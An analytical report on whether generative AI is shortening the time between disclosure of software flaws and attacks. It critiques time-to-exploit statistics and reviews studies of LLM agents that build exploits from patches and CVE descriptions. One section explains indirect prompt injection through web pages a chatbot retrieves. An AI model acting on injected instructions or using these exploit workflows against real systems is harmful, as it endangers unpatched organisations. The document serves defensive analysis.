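# Faster exploits and hostile web pages: how generative AI changes attacks on software and chatbots

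## What is the window between finding a software flaw and attacking through it?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as reading another customer's files or taking control of a server. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Some time usually passes between the discovery of a vulnerability and the first attack through it, and software makers and users depend on that time to write and install a fix, called a patch. Generative AI, which produces text, images and program code on request, can do part of the work of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which may leave less time for the fix. Chatbots built on generative AI also read web pages written by strangers, who can try to influence the chatbots through plain text.

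Software flaws are common. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, and attackers cannot use all of those, sometimes because no outside input reaches the faulty code.

### The life of one flaw

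Ferry, an invented example, is a program that hospitals and small firms use to send large files. In 2019 a programmer at Ferry's maker adds a feature that creates a preview image of each uploaded file. To do this, the server builds a command that includes the file's name, but the programmer forgets to make the server check what the name contains. From then on, anyone who uploads a file with a suitably chosen name can make the server run their own commands.

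Nobody notices the flaw for six years. An independent researcher finds it on 3 March 2025 and reports it to the vendor, Ferry's maker, on 5 March. They agree on an embargo, a period when both keep the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. The vendor releases the patch on 14 April and announces the flaw publicly two days later, in an entry in the industry's shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry is called a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and has a number of the form CVE-2026-1731. The vendor may have reserved the number weeks earlier, but a published entry needs a prose description and at least one public reference, so outsiders learn what is wrong when the entry is published.

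The first known attack comes on 28 April, when somebody uses the flaw to run commands on a law firm's server. A hospital that runs Ferry installs the patch on 19 May, after its technicians have tested it and found a quiet night to restart the server. The last user to install it, a two-person accountancy office, does so in October 2026.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before the vendor knows of it or has a fix. As far as anyone knows, Ferry's flaw was not one. (Ablon and Bogart use the word more broadly, for any vulnerability without a public fix, whether or not anyone has exploited it.) An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch available, that is still open on systems nobody has updated. Ferry's flaw became an n-day on 16 April. It remained a danger to the hospital until May and to the accountants for another seventeen months.

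Time-to-exploit is the time from public disclosure of a vulnerability to its first known exploitation, which was 12 days in this case. The figure is negative if exploitation came first. If a criminal group had independently found Ferry's flaw and used it on 24 February, before the researcher had seen it, the flaw would have been a zero-day with a time-to-exploit of minus 51 days. Remediation time is the time an organisation takes to install a fix after it becomes available. It was 35 days for the hospital and about a year and a half for the accountants.

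After the attack on the law firm, Ferry's flaw would also qualify for the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and affected organisations have a clear way to deal with it, normally installing an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, as do attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to record attacks. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does a proof of concept, which is code that researchers write to show that a flaw is real. In early December 2026 the catalog held 1,814 entries with a deadline for US federal agencies, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

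Those deadlines used to depend only on whether a flaw was listed. Since June 2026, listing has been one of four factors, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The others are whether outsiders can reach the system, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. Agencies get three days to patch flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors, compared with the 35 days the hospital took.

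Real flaws are less orderly than Ferry's. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, drew up an early model of this life cycle, and later models build on it. Their model has six states: birth, discovery, disclosure, release of a fix, publication and automation. Automation is when someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. *Windows of Vulnerability* stresses that the order is not fixed. Attackers may find a flaw before the vendor does, and some flaws never get a fix because nobody maintains the product any more.

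### Three things people mean by "the window"

When somebody says that "the window is closing", it is worth asking which window. The Ferry timeline contains at least three.

| Meaning | Starts | Ends | Length for Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to exploitation | 3 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 56 days |
| Disclosure to exploitation (time-to-exploit) | 16 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 12 days |
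| Patch release to installation (remediation time) | 14 April 2025 | 19 May 2025, at the hospital | 35 days |

The time from discovery to exploitation is perhaps what most people mean by the window, and it is the hardest interval to measure. Ferry's researcher knows when she found the flaw, but a criminal or an intelligence service that found it earlier would have had no reason to tell anyone. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. Its *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* concentrates on events that those involved in a disclosure can usually observe, presumably in part for this reason.

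Disclosure is easier to date, but security firms count from different events. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, counts from the release of the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, counts from public disclosure, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. For Ferry the first method gives 14 days and the second gives 12, but the two can differ by much more. In an older set of cases analysed by Google Cloud, the patch came out on the day of disclosure 59% of the time, but the average gap between patch and disclosure was about nine days, and for one Windows flaw it was five months.

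Remediation time depends on the user, not the attacker. Users are exposed when attacks begin before they install the patch. The hospital installed the patch 35 days after its release and the attacks began after 14, so for 21 days the hospital ran a server that somebody was known to be able to break into. If the attacks had begun one day after the release, the hospital would have been exposed for 34 days. Faster exploits therefore increase the danger even to an organisation that patches as promptly as before.

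### Why the delay used to protect people

Someone who knows about a flaw still has much to do before they can attack through it. An exploit developer usually starts with a proof of concept, which works against one version of the program in one configuration. To make it dependable, the developer has to get it working on other versions and in other settings, and can seldom test it on the real target. Differences in memory use, network delay or installed language can break it. Some attacks allow only one attempt, because a failure crashes the target program. Others need several vulnerabilities in a row, so one unreliable step makes the whole attack unreliable. Ablon and Bogart describe developers who listed versions and configurations in spreadsheets and tested each combination about a thousand times.

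Ablon and Bogart also measured how long exploits took to develop, using records RAND obtained from a private group of exploit developers covering 2002 to 2016. For the 159 exploits with usable dates, the median time from finding a vulnerability to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, about a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days. Ablon and Bogart rightly call this relatively fast, since the count begins after the vulnerability is found, and finding it generally took longer.

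The 22-day figure comes from experts who often worked on the same kinds of software and could reuse parts of earlier exploits, so a newcomer would have been slower. But the figures count calendar days, including periods when an unpromising flaw was set aside, so the hours of actual work may have been far fewer. The group was also building exploits for flaws that were still secret. Somebody attacking Ferry after 14 April has a patch to study, which is a different and often easier job.

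People who could do this work well were scarce. Ablon and Bogart put the top tier of researchers at somewhere between 300 and 3,000. That range comes from a few expert guesses that don't agree even on what to count, but even the upper figure is small compared with the number of computers there are to attack. A larger group below the top tier could write exploits for easier targets or adapt other people's code, and a much larger group below that could find bugs but went no further.

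Once a skilled person had published an exploit, the scarcity of such people mattered less. *State of Exploit Development*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched about 11,000 public exploits to CVE entries and found that they appeared on average 37 days after the patch. A user who patched within a month would often have been protected before the exploit was published, but 14% of the exploits came out before the patch did. These are publication dates, so someone with a private exploit could have attacked earlier.

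Scarcity probably also protected users by forcing attackers to choose among flaws. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that set the earlier federal deadlines, attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities in a record going back to 2019. Some of the rest were surely not worth exploiting, but others must have escaped because the people able to exploit them were busy with better targets. For the flaws that attackers did choose, the delay often gave no protection, since 42% were in use on the day of disclosure.

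Users also let much of the time they had pass without installing fixes. In 2000, before any AI system could write an exploit, Arbaugh and his co-authors showed in three case studies that systems stayed vulnerable long after fixes were available.

Generative AI could upset this arrangement. If a model can do some of the expert's work, an attacker needs fewer days and less skill, and flaws that nobody used to bother with may become worth exploiting. deSouza (2026), the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, argues this in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. He expects attackers at every skill level to become able to develop exploits, and he worries most about the number of exploits that organisations will face at once. Google sells products for this problem, which is a reason to look for independent figures, but the economic reasoning does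 not depend on who presents it.

### Chatbots that read the web

The language models that could speed up these attacks are also targets. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. Besides the user's question, the context usually contains instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has attached.

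A chatbot's context may also contain web pages. Suppose a technician at the hospital asks a chatbot which version of Ferry is safe to run. The model's training may have ended before the patch came out, so the software around the model searches the web, fetches some pages and adds their text to the context. This step is called retrieval. The pages might include the vendor's announcement, a news story and a forum post by someone unknown to both the technician and the chatbot company. The model then writes its answer with all of this text in its context.

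Many chatbots can also use tools. The model produces a request in an agreed format, for instance to open a page, send an email or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. The technician could ask an agent to find and install the right version of Ferry, and leave it to work unattended.

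A system like this can be attacked through what it reads, because the model receives the stranger's forum post as text, just as it receives the instructions it is supposed to follow. If the post also contains instructions, the model may act on them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The harm can range from a wrong answer to a wrong action, depending on which tools the model has.

Ferry's server also treated something a stranger had written, a file name, as a command. But a programmer could identify Ferry's flaw and remove it with a patch. With the chatbot, the browser, the search software and the program that runs the model may all work as their makers intended.

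There are therefore two claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other. The first is that AI shortens the window for ordinary software. When CISA (2026) announced the new federal rules, it said cautiously that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out. deSouza goes further, saying the time between disclosure and exploitation has "already largely vanished". The second claim is that an attack on a chatbot may not need a software flaw, in which case there may be no CVE to publish and no patch for the hospital to install.

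## How quickly are flaws exploited now, and how good are the figures?

Published figures for time-to-exploit in 2025 and 2026 range from minus seven days to 80 days. The lowest is Mandiant's estimated mean for 2025, from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The highest is a median for the first half of 2026, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). VulnCheck is a security company that keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, which is much longer than CISA's. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) gives a median of five days for 2025. The Zero Day Clock, a website by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, showed a median of zero days for 2026 in May, according to its *Methodology*.

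All these figures are based on many of the same attacks. They differ mainly in which flaws they cover and which two events they measure the time between.

| Source | Flaws covered | Start | End | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Flaws Mandiant tracks as exploited | Patch release | First known exploitation | Mean −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Severe flaws published in the year and later added to CISA's KEV catalog | Publication | KEV listing | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 (2025) |
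| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age first seen exploited in the period | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws, grouped by the year in the CVE number | CVE publication | First date in an exploitation catalogue, or for some older flaws the date of public exploit code | Median 0 days, mean 2.4 (2026, as of May) |

Ferry's flaw was exploited 14 days after the patch and 12 days after disclosure. If CISA had added the flaw to its catalog on 9 May, Rapid7's method would give 23 days for the same attack on the law firm.

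### What a negative average means

Mandiant has the longest series of figures for the average time to exploit a flaw. The average fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and then to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it had reached minus one day by 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is minus seven days.

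People also attribute two other figures to M-Trends 2026. The first, 44 days, is the average for 2020 and early 2021. The second, 10 hours, appears in FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* as Mandiant's median time from disclosure to a working exploit. But Mandiant reports a mean time from the patch, and that mean was negative, so the 10 hours must come from somewhere else, quite possibly from the Zero Day Clock on a particular day. FoxxeLabs' claim that attackers exploit 28.3% of disclosed vulnerabilities within 24 hours can't be right either, because the number of newly exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 was only 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period. A share of around 28% is plausible only among the flaws that attackers exploit at all.

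Mandiant's figure is easy to misread too. The average is negative only because it includes zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit six flaws 20 days before the patch and four flaws 10 days after it. The mean is minus 8 days. A user who patched within a week would have escaped the four later attacks but could not have patched in time for the other six. If the mix shifts to seven and three, the mean drops to minus 11 even though no attacker has become faster.

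Zero-days made up 61% of the flaws behind the 44-day average and 62% of those behind the 32-day average. Mandiant's researchers reasonably took this steady share as a sign that the fall between the two averages was real. In 2023 the share rose to 70% (97 of 138 flaws), according to Help Net Security, so some of the later fall probably comes from the higher share of zero-days.

The n-days on their own are more useful for deciding how fast to patch. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of the 41 n-days in the 2023 set within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. That is 5, 12 and 23 flaws. Only two took more than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. The sample is small, but it suggests that attackers were getting faster at exploiting flaws that already had a patch.

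Any time-to-exploit figure is also based only on the first known attacker. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more began exploiting it after Microsoft released patches in late July. The flaw's time-to-exploit is negative, but a company that patched on the first day would still have avoided attacks by the three later groups.

### Listing dates and attack dates

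Rapid7 looked at flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and that CISA, a US agency, later added to its KEV catalog. The median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days for flaws published in 2024 to 5.0 days for those published in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. CISA does not publish the date of first exploitation, a gap that Jericho (2026) complains about in *Zero Day Clock*. (Jericho works on VulnDB, the vulnerability database that Flashpoint sells.) If CISA's staff handled evidence faster in 2025 than in 2024, Rapid7's median would fall even if attacks came no sooner after publication.

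Rapid7 offers two further signs of acceleration, and both look weak. One is its count of exploited severe flaws, which includes 7 from 2022 and 146 from 2025. But the Zero Day Clock lists 450 exploited flaws with 2022 identifiers. Not all of those are severe, but it is hard to believe that only 7 are. Much of the rise must therefore come from better records.

The other sign comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. In a year, the number of flaws that scored 0.7 or more but had no known exploitation fell from 338 to 65. Rapid7 infers that attackers now exploit risky flaws almost immediately. But its count of exploited flaws rose by only 75, which cannot account for most of the drop of 273. Average EPSS scores also fell across critical flaws generally, so fewer flaws would have reached 0.7 whatever attackers did.

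VulnCheck's end point is better because it uses the earliest evidence of exploitation from any of its sources, but its results seem to contradict each other. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 23.6% of flaws in 2024 and 28.96% in 2025 were exploited on or before the day of CVE publication. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. The drop is larger when compared with the first half of 2025, for which Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* cites 32.1%. By this measure attackers became slower, but the median time to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, which would mean they became faster.

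VulnCheck's underlying counts resolve most of the contradiction.

| From CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day, or CVE still unpublished | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share exploited within a month barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The median fell because flaws more than a year old made up less of the list. That might have happened even if attackers got no faster. Organisations published 45% more CVEs in early 2026 than in the six months before, and when there are more new flaws to exploit, more of the exploited ones will be new.

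In the second row, almost as many flaws were recorded as exploited in the 1-to-31-day range in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. An effect of AI on patched flaws should appear in this row. But the increase could also come from earlier publication of CVE entries. If an entry comes out sooner, an attack that would have preceded it may now follow it, which moves the flaw from the first row to the second. VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 34 of the 495 flaws. Since the two rows together hold a steady share, earlier publication seems at least as likely an explanation as AI.

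VulnCheck also grouped flaws by the half-year in which their CVEs appeared and counted how many were exploited within 31 days. The count was about 200 for early 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. This is probably the fairest comparison in these sources, because every group has roughly the same time to be attacked. The 2026 count may still rise a little as late evidence comes in.

Figures from the autumn are mixed. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), written for Cisco's research group Talos, reports that CVEs had grown by 105% in a year and KEV entries by 37%, after growth of 30% the year before. CISA had listed 29% of the catalog's 2026 flaws on the day their CVEs came out, only two percentage points more than for 2025. Rapid7's figures for the third quarter are more alarming. Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026,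 *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), and 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Comparing the three days with the mean of 28.5 for 2025 doesn't establish that attackers became nine times faster, because figures for recent flaws have a problem of their own.

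### What happens when the counting stops early

Suppose vendors disclose five flaws on the same day, and attackers exploit them after 1, 3, 5, 40 and 400 days. The median is 5 days and the mean is 89.8. An analyst who calculates these figures on day 90 has to leave out the fifth flaw, because it has not been exploited yet. The median of the other four is 4 days and the mean is 12.25, which is 86% lower than the mean for all five, even though the attackers' behaviour is the same.

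Now suppose five flaws like these come out every January, and the analyst draws a chart in early April 2026. The bars for 2024 and 2025 stand at 89.8 days and the bar for 2026 at 12.25, so attacks seem to have become much faster this year. By April 2027 the bar for 2026 will have risen to 89.8, and the bar for 2027 will be the low one. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which means that observation ends before some of the events have happened. It distorts the median less than the mean, but the median is still affected if many of the missing attacks are slow ones.

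The Zero Day Clock had this problem in a severe form. Here are some rows of its table from 11 May 2026.

| Year in CVE number | Exploited flaws | Median, days | Mean, days | Exploited on or before publication day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% |

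A flaw disclosed on 1 January 2026 had been public for 130 days when the site compiled this table, so the 2026 figure could not have come near 771 days even if attackers had worked at the 2018 pace. The site's maintainers acknowledge in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* that right-censoring biases the values for 2025 and 2026 downward, at the bottom of a page that opens with a very long list of endorsements. Jericho found that the Clock's latest average was 1.6 days in March, and by May it was 2.4. Right-censoring would be expected to produce a rise like this over time, although changes to the data may have contributed.

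The bias runs the opposite way for the oldest flaws in the table, because hardly anybody kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018. CISA's catalog began in November 2021, and VulnCheck has existed only since 2021. If attackers used a flaw within a week of its disclosure in June 2018, but no catalog listed it until November 2021, the recorded time-to-exploit is about three and a half years. For many older flaws, the Clock instead uses the date when exploit code became public, which is usually earlier but is a different event. Jericho adds that attack-detection tools recorded attacks without CVE numbers for some 15 years, so somebody has to match the old sightings to flaws by hand.

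An earlier version of the site, described in Zero Day Clock's own notes, fitted a curve to the yearly medians, of the form

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018))

where a is the value in 2018 and b is the rate of decline. Values that are too high at the start and too low at the end both make b too large. Jericho mentions a resulting forecast of a one-minute average in 2028, and it deserves very little weight.

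The start date is unreliable as well. A CVE entry may come out long after a flaw is public. Jericho cites CVE-1999-0145, which covers a flaw disclosed in 1983. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw and its patch on 1 March, attackers use it on 20 March, and the CVE comes out on 1 April. Users had 19 days to install the patch, but the Clock records minus 12 days and counts the flaw as a zero-day. This is probably one reason the Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB had 89. Jericho's employer sells the competing data, and he is scathing about some of the Clock's supporters, but his point about dates is sound.

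The share of flaws exploited by publication day in 2026 is 68%, 29% or 23%, depending on how it is measured. The Clock's 68% comes from 44 flaws so recent that slower attacks had yet to happen. Rosendahl's 29% counts a flaw only if CISA listed it on the day of its CVE, so it misses attacks that CISA learned about later. VulnCheck's 23% includes flaws from many earlier years, which lower the share because they can no longer be exploited on publication day.

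By September 2026, the maintainers of Zero Day Clock had redesigned the site. It now shows published and exploited flaws as separate counts, compares each year only with earlier years at the same date, and includes a warning that its dates are listing dates. When it compares flaws by severity, it gives every year's flaws the same 90-day window. In the example above, this rule gives 12.25 days for every year, correctly showing no trend, but it also excludes the 400-day attack from every year.

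Rapid7's three-day average for the third quarter needs the same treatment before it can show that exploitation has sped up. If it covers flaws disclosed in that quarter, none of them can have taken much more than three months to be exploited, while a flaw disclosed in early 2025 could have taken a year or more.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Something other than AI started the fall in the time attackers take to exploit flaws, though AI may have sped it up. In the Zero Day Clock's table, the median had already dropped from 771 days to 68 for flaws with 2021 numbers, which is nine-tenths of the whole decline. Mandiant's average halved between 2018 and 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it was some time before any chatbot could write a serious exploit. Popular accounts still credit AI with nearly all of the decline. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes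 and quantifies the effects of AI on software* (2026) credits an "AI singularity" with a fall from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026.

Companies that investigate break-ins say AI plays a modest role in them. Mandiant saw attackers use it to do reconnaissance, deceive people and develop malware, but Kutscher writes that the company does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Rapid7 attributes faster attacks partly to AI and much of the rest to specialisation among criminals, with some acting as brokers who break into companies and sell the access. Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

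These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because an exploit written by a model looks much like any other when it reaches a server. Investigators will notice AI when malware contacts a language model during an attack, as the PROMPTFLUX family does, but they will mostly miss it when an attacker used a chatbot beforehand to understand a patch, so the 8% could be far too low. Mandiant's judgement also concerns 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

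The people who watch for attacks have become much better at detecting them. VulnCheck added a large new source, CrowdSec, in 2025, and in October of that year it began to include attacks on its own decoy systems in its list. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, shows how this can affect the figures. OpenEMR is a free program for medical records. On 8 November 2026 VulnCheck published CVEs for a large batch of flaws in it, then set up vulnerable copies of the program in seven countries. The first attacks arrived on 9 November. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from only 12 internet addresses. Five of the flaws now have a time-to-exploit of about a day. Without the decoys, the same attacks might have come to light months later or never. None of the eight flaws was in CISA's catalog, so figures based only on that catalog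 would omit these attacks.

Public exploit code may also speed up exploitation. An older study, Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v7*, found that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when exploit code was out before the patch. Mandiant found no consistent link in its 2023 data between when an exploit was released and when it was used, perhaps because so many of the flaws were zero-days, whose attackers didn't need public code.

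AI has certainly increased the amount of such code, or of files that look like it. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and its *Real world exploit report* (2026) links much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which does not work. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a prominent disclosure, and that his team most often rejects submissions because they contain no exploit code. Such fakes can distort the statistics. The early version of the Zero Day Clock accepted the creation date of a public proof of concept as a possible end point, so a chatbot could cut the measured time-to-exploit to an hour by producing a harmless file.

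Better data could separate these causes, because each should affect the record differently. If CISA is only listing flaws faster, the gap between first attack and listing will shrink while the gap between disclosure and first attack stays the same. Publishing the dates of both first attack and listing would show whether this is the cause. If the growth comes from new sensors, it should disappear from a count that uses only the older ones. More zero-days would lower the overall mean without changing the mean for n-days.

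If AI is writing exploits from patches, attackers should be exploiting n-days sooner. The change should be largest for flaws with no public exploit code and for obscure products, which the few skilled exploit developers used to ignore. It should also grow after stronger models are released. The closest thing to a test of this is VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days, which has held steady at about 200, with no jump up to June 2026. Flaws that AI helped to find were also not exploited more than others. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. These figures make a large effect by mid-2026 unlikely, at least among attacks that somebody noticed. A smaller effect, or one that began over the summer, is still possible.

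AI companies could provide more direct evidence by matching the user accounts that worked on a particular flaw with the date of the first attack that exploited it. Laboratory tests can also avoid the problem of uncertain dates, because the experimenter knows exactly when the model received the patch and when it produced a working exploit.

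## How does AI turn a security patch into a working exploit?

A vendor fixes a flaw by sending customers corrected code, and attackers can use that code to find where the flaw was. When Ferry's maker released its patch on 14 April, anyone who had kept the old version could compare the two and work out which flaw the maker had fixed. Security researchers call this patch comparison. Whoever attacked the law firm on 28 April may well have spent much of the intervening two weeks doing it.

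### From patch to exploit

The attacker usually starts with the advisory, the vendor's short public notice about the flaw. They learn from Ferry's advisory which versions have the flaw and that anyone who can upload files can run commands on the server. They can then limit their search to the code that handles uploads.

Next, the attacker compares the two versions. If the vendor distributes readable source code, a standard tool lists every changed line in seconds. Many commercial products come only as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. For these, the attacker needs special software that matches up the parts of the two versions and picks out the pairs that differ. Either way, the list of changes is usually too long, because vendors often put a security fix in the same release as new features and unrelated repairs. Ferry's April release might contain 300 changes,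 one of which adds a check on file names just before the server creates a preview image.

The attacker can infer the flaw from that check. The new version rejects certain file names, so the old version presumably did something harmful with them. But the changed lines seldom show whether an outsider can get such a name to that point in the program, or whether the attack works only with certain settings. To find out, the attacker installs the old version on their own machine and uploads a file with a name that the new version would reject.

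The first attempt usually fails. The attacker reads the error message, works out how far the file name got, changes something and tries again until the unpatched server runs a harmless test command. They then try the same upload on the patched version. If it fails there, the exploit almost certainly uses the flaw that the vendor fixed.

For a person, the slow parts are understanding unfamiliar code and getting the old version to run. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* that reproducing a single web vulnerability by hand often takes days or weeks, partly because the person has to set up the software, its dependencies and its login system. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, cite an earlier project in which 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing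 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw.

A language model speeds up the reading most. It can go through 300 changes in minutes and pick out the few that look like security fixes. It can also write test inputs and interpret error messages faster than a person. Installing and restarting the old version of Ferry takes as long as before, but an agent can keep working overnight, and an attacker can run many agents at once on different flaws.

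The work also suits an agent because the test has a plain result. Language models often write code that looks right and doesn't work, and in most jobs a person has to notice the mistake. Here the test server either runs the command or doesn't, so a bad attempt costs a little money and nothing else. Suppose each attempt on Ferry has a 5% chance of success, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

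1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. If an attempt costs 20 cents, the average cost of a working exploit is 0.20 / 0.05, or $4. Real attempts are not independent. A model that has misread the patch may make the same mistake fifty times, but one that learns from the error messages will do better on its later attempts than on its first.

All this depends on a sound test. An agent that has to make a certain file appear on the server may find a way to create it without using the flaw. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberGym, a set of test problems that guards against this by counting an input only if it crashes the unpatched version of the program and not the patched one. An attacker with a patch can run the same check, which is a second advantage over someone hunting for an unknown flaw.

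### Automatic exploits before and after language models

Brumley and colleagues (2008) automated much of this long before language models could help, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They concentrated on patches that add a check on the program's input. If C(x) is true when an input x passes the new check, an attacker wants an x that satisfies

reaches(x) and not C(x)

where reaches(x) means that x gets as far as the place where the vendor added the check. Brumley's team translated the relevant part of the program into logical conditions and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for values meeting such conditions. From ordinary Windows updates they produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, typically within minutes, though some of those exploits could only crash or freeze the program.

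The method needed a flaw whose fix was a simple check and a path through the program short enough for the solver to handle, so it did not make exploit writing routine. Chen and colleagues describe the many non-AI methods of the following years as effective but custom-made, and unlikely to work on other kinds of flaw. A solver also can't use knowledge of what a file name or a login page is for unless somebody writes it down in logic. A language model learns much of this knowledge from its training text, less precisely but for almost every kind of software.

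*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) tested how much a CVE description helps an AI agent exploit a known flaw. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a command line, a web browser and a few other tools, and had it attack 15 known flaws in copies of the affected software. With the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without it, the agent exploited one (7%). The other models tested and two standard scanning programs exploited none.

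An average run cost $3.52 and 40% of runs succeeded, so each success cost an average of $8.80. However, the sample was small, and many of the flaws were in simple web software. The agent could also search the web, where it might have found published exploit code. The experiment does show how much the description mattered, since GPT-4 could exploit a flaw from its public description but could rarely find the flaw on its own.

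### What agents could do in 2025

Ullah and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Their system, CVE-GENIE, starts from a CVE number and divides the job among several agents. One collects the old code, the patch and any advisories, and condenses them into notes. Another uses read-only tools to examine the old code and list what the program needs to run. Others install the program, write the exploit and write a separate test of whether the exploit works. For several of these jobs, a critic agent checks the work and sends it back with corrections.

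Even the divisions that look fussy address real causes of failure. The installation instructions for one version of Lunary, a web program, gave the wrong locations for its settings files, and agents consistently missed the error unless a separate agent had studied the code first. When Ullah's team gave the whole task to o3, an advanced OpenAI model of the time, without the surrounding system, the model could not reproduce any flaws.

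The full system reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%) published between June 2024 and May 2025. The flaws came from 267 projects in 22 programming languages. The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average covers the failures too, each success cost about $5.44, still far less than ten hours of an expert's time.

CVE-GENIE achieved its 51% success rate using whatever information was public, which sometimes included a proof of concept. For its worked example, a flaw in the database query library sqlparse, the advisory already contained an input that crashed the program. Turning that input into a verified exploit is useful, but much easier than starting from changed lines of code. The software was also mostly open source. An attacker with only Ferry's patch and a vague advisory would probably succeed less than 51% of the time, at least with the models of 2025.

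Liu and colleagues, writing in October 2025, were more pessimistic. They first tried 20 agents on three web flaws and scored them on 16 criteria, such as stability and error handling. They then tested the best three, OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI, on 80 web software flaws disclosed from 2024 onward. In this second test, the agents did each stage separately, with correct answers supplied for the earlier stages, and then did the whole job alone.

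The agents did reasonably well on flaws in a single library, which they could test with a short script. They consistently failed on flaws in full web services, where a web server, a database and perhaps a login system must all run together. Agents often ran their exploit code without triggering the flaw, because the setup was wrong or they had not logged in properly. When Liu's team withheld part of the login information, performance fell by more than a third. The test excluded projects larger than 30 megabytes, so it left out the largest web products, which are probably harder to set up.

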